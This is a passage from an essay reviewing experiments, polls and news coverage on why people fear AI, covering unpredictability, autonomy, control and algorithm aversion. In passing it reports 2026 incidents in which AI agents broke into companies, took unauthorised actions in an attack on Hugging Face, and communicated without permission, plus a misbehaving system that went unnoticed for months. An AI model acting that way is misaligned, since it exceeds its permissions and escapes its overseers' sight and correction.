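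Waytz and colleagues think people attribute minds to machines because they want to understand them. In their experiment, 63 people watched videos of a robot that stopped before finishing each action. Some participants had to predict its next move and earned a dollar for each correct answer. These participants credited the robot with more of a mind (2.20 out of 7) than those who only watched (1.65), even though the robot behaved the same way for both groups.

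Thinking of a machine as having a mind may also make it feel more predictable. In the last experiment, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. The researchers asked them to treat two of these as human and to describe the other two objectively. Participants felt they understood and could predict the two they had humanised slightly better. People have a lifetime of practice at predicting others by considering what they want, and this method can work on machines. Someone who imagines that a robot vacuum cleaner is "hungry" when its battery runs low will correctly expect it to go back to its charger.

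This counts against the idea that people find a machine unpredictable because they think it has a mind. It does not rule out that such a belief causes fear in another way. Someone who believes that a machine has its own interests may confidently predict that it will act against theirs. They would then fear its supposed motives rather than its unpredictability. Such a fear would also fit Johnson and Verdicchio's account, in which people imagine a machine with interests of its own.

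None of these experiments measured fear. Participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient than the predictable ones, as one would expect if the unpredictable gadgets annoyed them. The museum visitors in all three groups liked the robot about equally.

### Autonomous robots and threat

Some evidence suggests that the word "autonomous" makes people treat a machine more like a person. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) cites an experiment by Lima and colleagues in which people were more willing to grant rights to AIs and robots described as "fully autonomous". It also cites a study in which children showed more moral concern for a robot that seemed to move by itself than for one that a person controlled. Both results show that autonomy can bring out sympathy, though not that people thought the machines had free will. Johnson and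 Verdicchio do not discuss this sympathy.

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) is the closest test of the whole argument. Participants watched videos of robots doing various tasks. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that they were not and could only follow commands. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) reports that the participants were 176 people in the United States, recruited online.

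People in the first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources, safety and human identity. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. The attitude questionnaire asks whether people would feel "uneasy" or "nervous" in various situations with robots, so it comes fairly close to measuring fear.

But the researchers varied autonomy and disobedience together. A watering system that measures soil humidity is autonomous, yet it still switches off when its owner tells it to. Someone who feels threatened by a robot that can ignore commands has not misunderstood anything, because the researchers said that it could. To test Johnson and Verdicchio's explanation, they would have to call a robot autonomous, say nothing about commands, and ask participants whether they thought it could disobey. The threat to jobs also has little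 to do with unpredictability, since a reliable robot is more likely to replace a worker than an unreliable one is.

Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) looked at control more directly in *Stay back, clever thing!*, a laboratory study in which 125 people met a virtual reality character that they believed to be a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Participants' sense of control over the situation and their views on human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. Everyone met a supposedly autonomous character, so the study can't show that autonomy made them feel threatened. It does suggest that people may feel threatened for reasons besides safety.

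Johnson and Verdicchio write that many people feared the first modern computers because thinking machines seemed to undermine what makes humans special. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) separates this worry from fear of harm. Participants who were led to believe that robots could have conscious minds saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness than other participants did (an average of 5.06, compared with 4.08), but not to human safety (4.21 and 4.33). They also expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff, so believing that a machine has a mind does not always lead to fear of it. However, Grundke reports in a dissertation defended in 2023 that people can react negatively to machines that appear to be conscious.

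Autonomy without disobedience has weaker effects. In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) had 163 German students read about VIVA, a robot with either high or low autonomy. Those who read about the more autonomous version felt more torn about it, although they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for students' general commitment to technology.

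*Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups* (Dust, Soleymani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 participants in 18 online support groups led by an animated robot. A hidden operator always controlled the robot, but half the groups believed it was autonomous. Participants in those groups moved their heads more in time with one another. Across all the groups, stronger coordination was associated with fewer negative feelings after the session. But people with more negative attitudes towards robots also showed more coordination, so participants may have moved together because they were at ease or because they were wary of the robot.

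### Control and distrust

People can refuse to rely on a machine without being afraid of it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had already seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

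People have little reason to fear a formula that predicts students' marks, so the participants' choices show distrust rather than fear. That distrust may also have little to do with unpredictability. A person who expects a machine to be perfect will be disappointed by its first mistake, even if its mistakes follow a regular pattern. *Psychology of Robots and AI* lists expectations of perfection among the possible explanations for algorithm aversion, along with opacity and having responsibility without control.

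A second paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, published in 2018, shows that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. When participants had to accept the forecasts unchanged, only about a third chose to use the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points on a hundred-point scale, about three-quarters did. In a later experiment, a limit of two points worked about as well as a limit of ten. Adjusting a forecast by two points does almost nothing to make a model more predictable or to prevent a large error, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result even if they could barely change it.

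This matters for safety because a company could make users more willing to rely on an AI agent by giving them a setting that hardly affects what it does. Users would feel more in control, but the agent would be no closer to meeting a specification.

Distrust of algorithms is also far from universal. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported experiments in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People may even rely on a machine that behaves at random. In the second experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats in a simulated military task and then learned whether a robot agreed with them. The robot disagreed at random, and when it did, participants reversed their judgement 67.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 65.0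 to 41.3 per cent. They presumably did not realise the disagreement was random, so the robot's unpredictability gave them no reason to be suspicious.

### The effect of the name

In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues tested whether calling a system an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence changes how people see it. In two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, they varied only the term for a system that makes or supports decisions. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and, in some situations, how much they trusted it.

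These experiments support Johnson and Verdicchio's general point that people judge a machine partly by the words others use for it. But someone can think a system is complex without thinking it has free will, and can trust it less without fearing it. The effect of wording also makes studies harder to compare, because an experiment on "robots" may get a different answer from one on "computer programs", even if the participants imagine machines that do the same thing.

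### When people enjoy unpredictability

People enjoy unpredictability in card games and detective novels, so it is not frightening in itself. *The Pleasures of Uncertainty* (Timothy Wilson and colleagues, 2005) reports that strangers who were given a card with a dollar coin attached stayed in a good mood for longer when the card's wording made the gift harder to explain. People can even enjoy fear. In a study published in 2020, Marc Andersen and colleagues followed 110 visitors through a Danish haunted house and found that they enjoyed it most when they were moderately frightened. The visitors had chosen to be there and knew that the actors would not hurt them.

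Some people find small robots engaging rather than threatening when they behave unpredictably. Elaine Short and colleagues reported in 2010 that people playing rock-paper-scissors against a robot became more engaged when it cheated, and saw it as having more of a mind. In a 2011 experiment by Friederike Eyssel and colleagues, people who expected to meet a robot accepted it more if they had been told that its behaviour was unpredictable.

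The reaction can be different with a heavy machine that is free to walk around. *Safe Spot* (2024) reports interviews with people who had been near Spot, a four-legged robot. Some said that sudden or inconsistent movements made it seem unpredictable and left them feeling less safe. One noticed that it sometimes kept walking and sometimes stopped. These interviews show only what people believed made them uneasy. Participants who had met such a robot before also rated it slightly less safe than those who had only seen videos (3.3 and 3.5). The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so other differences between them might explain the small gap.

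Together with the shock experiments, these results suggest that unpredictability frightens people when they think they could get hurt and cannot do much about it. Researchers could test this fairly easily with a language model by varying how random its answers are and, separately, whether it can only chat or can also send emails from the participant's account. If unpredictability is frightening in itself, the more random model should make people more anxious in both cases. If it matters only when harm is possible, randomness should increase anxiety much more when the model can send emails. The researchers would also have to check that participants noticed the randomness, since those in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues did not. Having some participants approve each email before it is sent would show whether control reduces anxiety even when the model is just as hard to predict.

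## What surveys and news coverage show about public fear of AI

Experiments can show what makes people anxious in a laboratory, but not how many people fear AI or what they fear about it. Pollsters asked about this many times in 2026 and found widespread worry, much of it about things other than AI's unpredictability. News coverage also matters, because most people have never seen an AI agent misbehave and know of such cases only from reports.

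### Dread and the unknown

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some technologies frighten people more than others. Paul Slovic summarised this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes the 1978 study that this research took its method from. In that study, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, including how new the risk is, how well science understands it, how much control people have over it and how much they dread it.

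The researchers then looked for scales that rise and fall together. In this invented example, people have rated four hazards from 1 to 7:

| Hazard | Dreaded | Deadly | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Handguns | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A food colouring | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Bicycles | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

People tend to rate the hazards they dread as deadly, and to rate new hazards as the ones science knows least about. But a hazard can rate high on dread and deadliness and low on newness and scientific uncertainty. Each hazard's four ratings can therefore be replaced by two scores, one for each pair of scales, with little loss of information. A statistical method called factor analysis finds such groups of scales when there are many more scales and hazards.

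Slovic called the two main factors "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk includes lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. Unknown risk covers risks that are new, hard to observe, slow to appear or poorly understood. People's judgements of risk were much more closely related to dread risk than to unknown risk. If AI fits this pattern, people should be more afraid of a machine they cannot stop than of one they merely cannot predict. But "control" on these scales means whether people exposed to a hazard can protect themselves, not whether engineers can keep a machine to its specification.

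Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on nine similar scales. Two components again accounted for almost 80 per cent of the variation, but the first accounted for most of that and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought each item was. Ratings of how new and how unknown a risk was were related to this first component at least as closely as to the second. Across such a wide range of hazards, people do not separate what they dread from what they do not understand as clearly as Slovic's two factors suggest.

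*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines what people in Germany think of many possible developments in AI. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, respondents tended to see these developments as risky and of limited benefit. Perceived benefit was the best predictor of their overall judgement. Perceived risk mattered less, and perceived likelihood did not matter at all. In many studies, people rate useful technologies as safer, so some of the risk they report may reflect how little use they see in a technology.

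### Who is anxious about AI

People who find uncertainty hard to bear also seem to be more afraid of AI. *From Locus of Control to Fear* surveyed 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults in four countries in July 2023. It measured how much they worried about an uncertain future and how much uncertainty left them feeling unable to act. People who scored higher on either measure were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. Feeling in control of one's own life had no direct relation to this fear.

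This is some of the most direct survey evidence that fear of AI is related to uncertainty. But the participants were mostly young women who answered an online form, and the study does not show that the link is specific to AI. Someone who cannot bear uncertainty may be just as afraid of flying or exams.

Many other studies use a questionnaire that Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang published in 2019. *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* lists its four parts: anxiety about learning to use AI, about losing jobs to it, about "AI configuration" (mainly humanlike machines) and about "sociotechnical blindness". "Sociotechnical blindness" is Johnson and Verdicchio's term for overlooking the humans behind a machine, but its questions are about fears that AI will be misused, that it will malfunction and get out of control, or that it will lead to autonomous robots. People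 who fear misuse are thinking about the humans behind the machine, so a high score can mean almost the opposite of what the name suggests. The score also doesn't show whether a person finds AI unpredictable.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The wording of a question affects how many people seem worried. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected people and found more negative than positive views in all five. The table shows three of these surveys and a poll from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

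| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 9% excited |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
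| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent of respondents chose it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of the respondents were unsure or did not answer. Strong enthusiasm is rare in all of these results, and strong hostility is also rare where pollsters measured it.

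Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports more dramatic figures. When asked how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38 per cent of Americans said very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent. This does not mean that 73 per cent expect a catastrophe, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern.

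The same poll asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Of the respondents, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI and 33 per cent worried more about the agents. The poll also found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Johnson and Verdicchio advise people to worry about those who build and use the machines, as most of these respondents already did.

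The choice Quinnipiac offered is also too simple for the cases in the news that summer. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved both unauthorised actions by agents and mistakes by the people in charge of them. Someone who worries about careless companies would not know which answer to pick.

Other polls found concern about both kinds of harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Marketplace reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, conducted in spring. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. A system could do either while behaving exactly as its owners intended.

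Concern also varies with politics. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, from 2021, found that conservatives were more averse to AI in tasks with serious consequences. According to Roser, Pew found that 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI by June 2026. The questions differ, so this may not be a real reversal. If it is, a change in how well each group understands programs is unlikely to explain it.

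### Opinion before and after the incidents

Slovic argued in 1987 that a small accident can cause great alarm if it involves an unfamiliar technology, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause less alarm, since people think they know how trains fail. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were small accidents involving an unfamiliar technology, so his theory would predict a sharp rise in worry.

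The polls do not show a rise in fear over the summer. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good, almost the same as in March. But the break-ins hardly touched people's daily lives, so someone could have become much more afraid of rogue agents and still have given the same answer.

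Reuters reported that negative views had risen from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The margin of error was about 3 points for each poll and about 4.2 points (3 × √2) for the difference between the two, so the rise may be chance. The August figure also does not measure opinion before the incidents, because the attack on Hugging Face had been in the news since July.

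A larger change came earlier, between 2021 and 2023. When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, with slightly different wording that referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", people who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By 2023, 52 per cent were more concerned, the same share as in June 2026. Most of the increase therefore followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and came well before any agent had broken into a company.

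### Whether people name unpredictability

None of these polls asked whether people worry about AI because they cannot predict it. Several asked about control, which is related but different. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about 8 in 10 adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. A question about control cannot measure fear, because a person who expects no trouble would also prefer AI to stay under control.

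Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that the Russian polling firm Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online on 3–6 November, asking whether fears that AI may get out of human control are justified or exaggerated. Eighteen per cent said the fears were definitely justified, 41 per cent said they were probably justified, and 31 per cent considered them exaggerated. The share who considered them justified rose with age, from 49 per cent among people under 30 to 68 per cent among those over 60. In the American poll by AP and NORC, by contrast, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, although that question was about how fast AI is developing.

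Even the Russian question does not show why people think AI will escape control. They may think so because it is unpredictable, because it will have aims of its own, or because companies will be careless with it. Johnson and Verdicchio's explanation involves the first two reasons, but the question does not distinguish them from the third.

In the Los Angeles Times article, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which robots try to exterminate humanity, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." This is control in Slovic's sense. Theusch imagines trucks running on the motorway day and night, and his job would be at greater risk if they drove more predictably.

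Essayists have linked unpredictability to fear more readily than pollsters have. Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, writes that AI evokes the fear people attach to monsters because they cannot foresee what it will do. The comparison is plausible for some people, but Tlili is interpreting culture and did not ask people what they fear.

### How the news describes AI

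Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016, and had crowdworkers rate each passage about AI. Coverage grew sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. But worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs became more common in the last years of the period. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore wrote when the fear of losing control was growing in the press, although it was still far from the main theme of the coverage.

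Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund compared news articles about AI from the six months before ChatGPT's release with those from the six months after. They found that coverage increased about tenfold and linked AI more closely with danger. The human qualities that journalists ascribed to AI also changed. Pew recorded its jump in concern at about the same time, but the timing does not show that the articles caused it, since many people were also trying ChatGPT for themselves.

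Loss of control is one of many AI dangers reported in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort the harms in news from around the world. Its categories include malfunctions, false information, online crime and the concentration of power in a few companies. Problems with the regulation of AI made up about 6 per cent, or 2,926 items.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how frightening news about AI affects people. Their three experiments, published in 2025, included more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Different groups read different accounts of what AI might do. Warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained more worried about immediate problems such as discrimination and lost jobs. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes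 as saying that talk of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. News coverage can therefore increase the fear of uncontrolled AI without making it people's main fear about AI.

Journalists can take a plot for such stories from fiction. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, finds that films from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *The Matrix* share the idea of a machine that becomes conscious, goes beyond its programming and turns on its makers. Johnson and Verdicchio describe a very similar chain of thought. Goode adds that reporters use *The Terminator* both to suggest what AI might do and to mock people who worry about it.

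Corrections of alarming news can also be wrong. Goode's example of sensational coverage is the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, in 2018, and he writes that no driver, human or machine, could have avoided the crash. American investigators later found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian, and the person employed to watch the road had been looking at a phone.

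### Move 37 and the Facebook chatbots

Press coverage of unexpected AI behaviour varies, and some of it is admiring. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that commentators at first thought it might be a mistake. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, and it estimated that a human would choose this move about once in 10,000 times. It won the game, and the match by four to one. Journalists and players described the move as creative and even beautiful.

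In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to negotiate over imaginary books, hats and balls. Each chatbot learned from conversations between people and then practised against another chatbot. It earned points for the value of the items it obtained, but none for writing correct English. Some began writing strings of repeated words that still worked as offers between chatbots. The researchers wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable. That July, news outlets ran headlines saying that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language, and some claimed that its engineers had panicked.

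Both systems surprised their makers, and neither could do much harm. AlphaGo could only place stones on a board, and the chatbots could only exchange messages about hats. But everyone could see that move 37 had helped win a game with known rules, whereas nobody outside the project could read the chatbots' messages, so readers could imagine a secret. The words "shut down" also suggested that people had only just regained control.

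The contrast is less complete than it looks. Goode describes the Go match as a publicity event for Google, whose engineers were there to explain how remarkable their program was. He found awe in the online comments but also unease, partly because the program's makers did not seem to know where it would lead. Two famous stories are also not enough to show how journalists usually treat such surprises.

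*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern, and the chatbots are a good example. But an exaggerated story can later become roughly accurate. The 2017 headlines about machines talking among themselves were misleading, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were communicating without permission.

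### Whether knowledge reduces fear

If people are afraid of AI because they misunderstand it, those who know more should be less afraid. Some studies fit this. Among the 1,482 nursing students in *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, the correlation between AI literacy and AI anxiety was −0.434. Statistically, differences in literacy account for about 19 per cent of the differences in anxiety (0.434² ≈ 0.19). *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* links higher literacy among trainee teachers to lower anxiety, and lower anxiety to fewer negative attitudes, but shows no direct link between literacy and negative attitudes. In the Chapman survey, too, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. The Marketplace correspondent could not tell from the data whether using AI had reassured them or enthusiasts were more likely to use it.

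Part of this correlation may come from the way the questionnaires measure literacy and anxiety. Many tests of AI literacy ask people to rate their own abilities, and Wang and Wang's anxiety questionnaire asks whether learning about AI makes them nervous. A confident student can score high on literacy and low on anxiety without understanding how a program works.

*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* proposes that people who know little about AI may see a chatbot as a "black box" and become more anxious about its unpredictability, while those who know more find it more predictable. This is plausible for someone who thinks a chatbot has moods, because learning how it works could correct that belief. But an accurate explanation would also tell people that developers cannot work out how a model will behave by reading its weights, and some might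 find that more worrying than what they had imagined.

In *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (2020), Lemay, Basnet and Doleck tried to test Johnson and Verdicchio's view by surveying 65 computing students in the United States. Students who felt insecure or uncomfortable with technology scored higher on all four parts of the anxiety questionnaire. Students who were more enthusiastic about technology scored slightly higher on one part, "sociotechnical blindness". Lemay and colleagues concluded that, contrary to Johnson and Verdicchio, explaining the true state of AI would not calm people. Their results do not support this, because they neither explained AI to the students nor measured what the students knew about it. To test the claim, researchers would have to explain AI accurately to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare how afraid the two halves were.

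Experts provide a harder test, since they are unlikely to believe that a computer has free will just because someone calls it autonomous. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did. But experts disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI on work too difficult for them to check, 41 per cent agreed, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the idea.

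Experts who were already worried may have been more likely to read about safety, so reading about it may not have changed their minds. Still, their doubts are hard to attribute to ignorance of how computers work. Somebody has to notice that a system is misbehaving before anyone can turn it off for that reason, and in Anthropic's case noticing took months.
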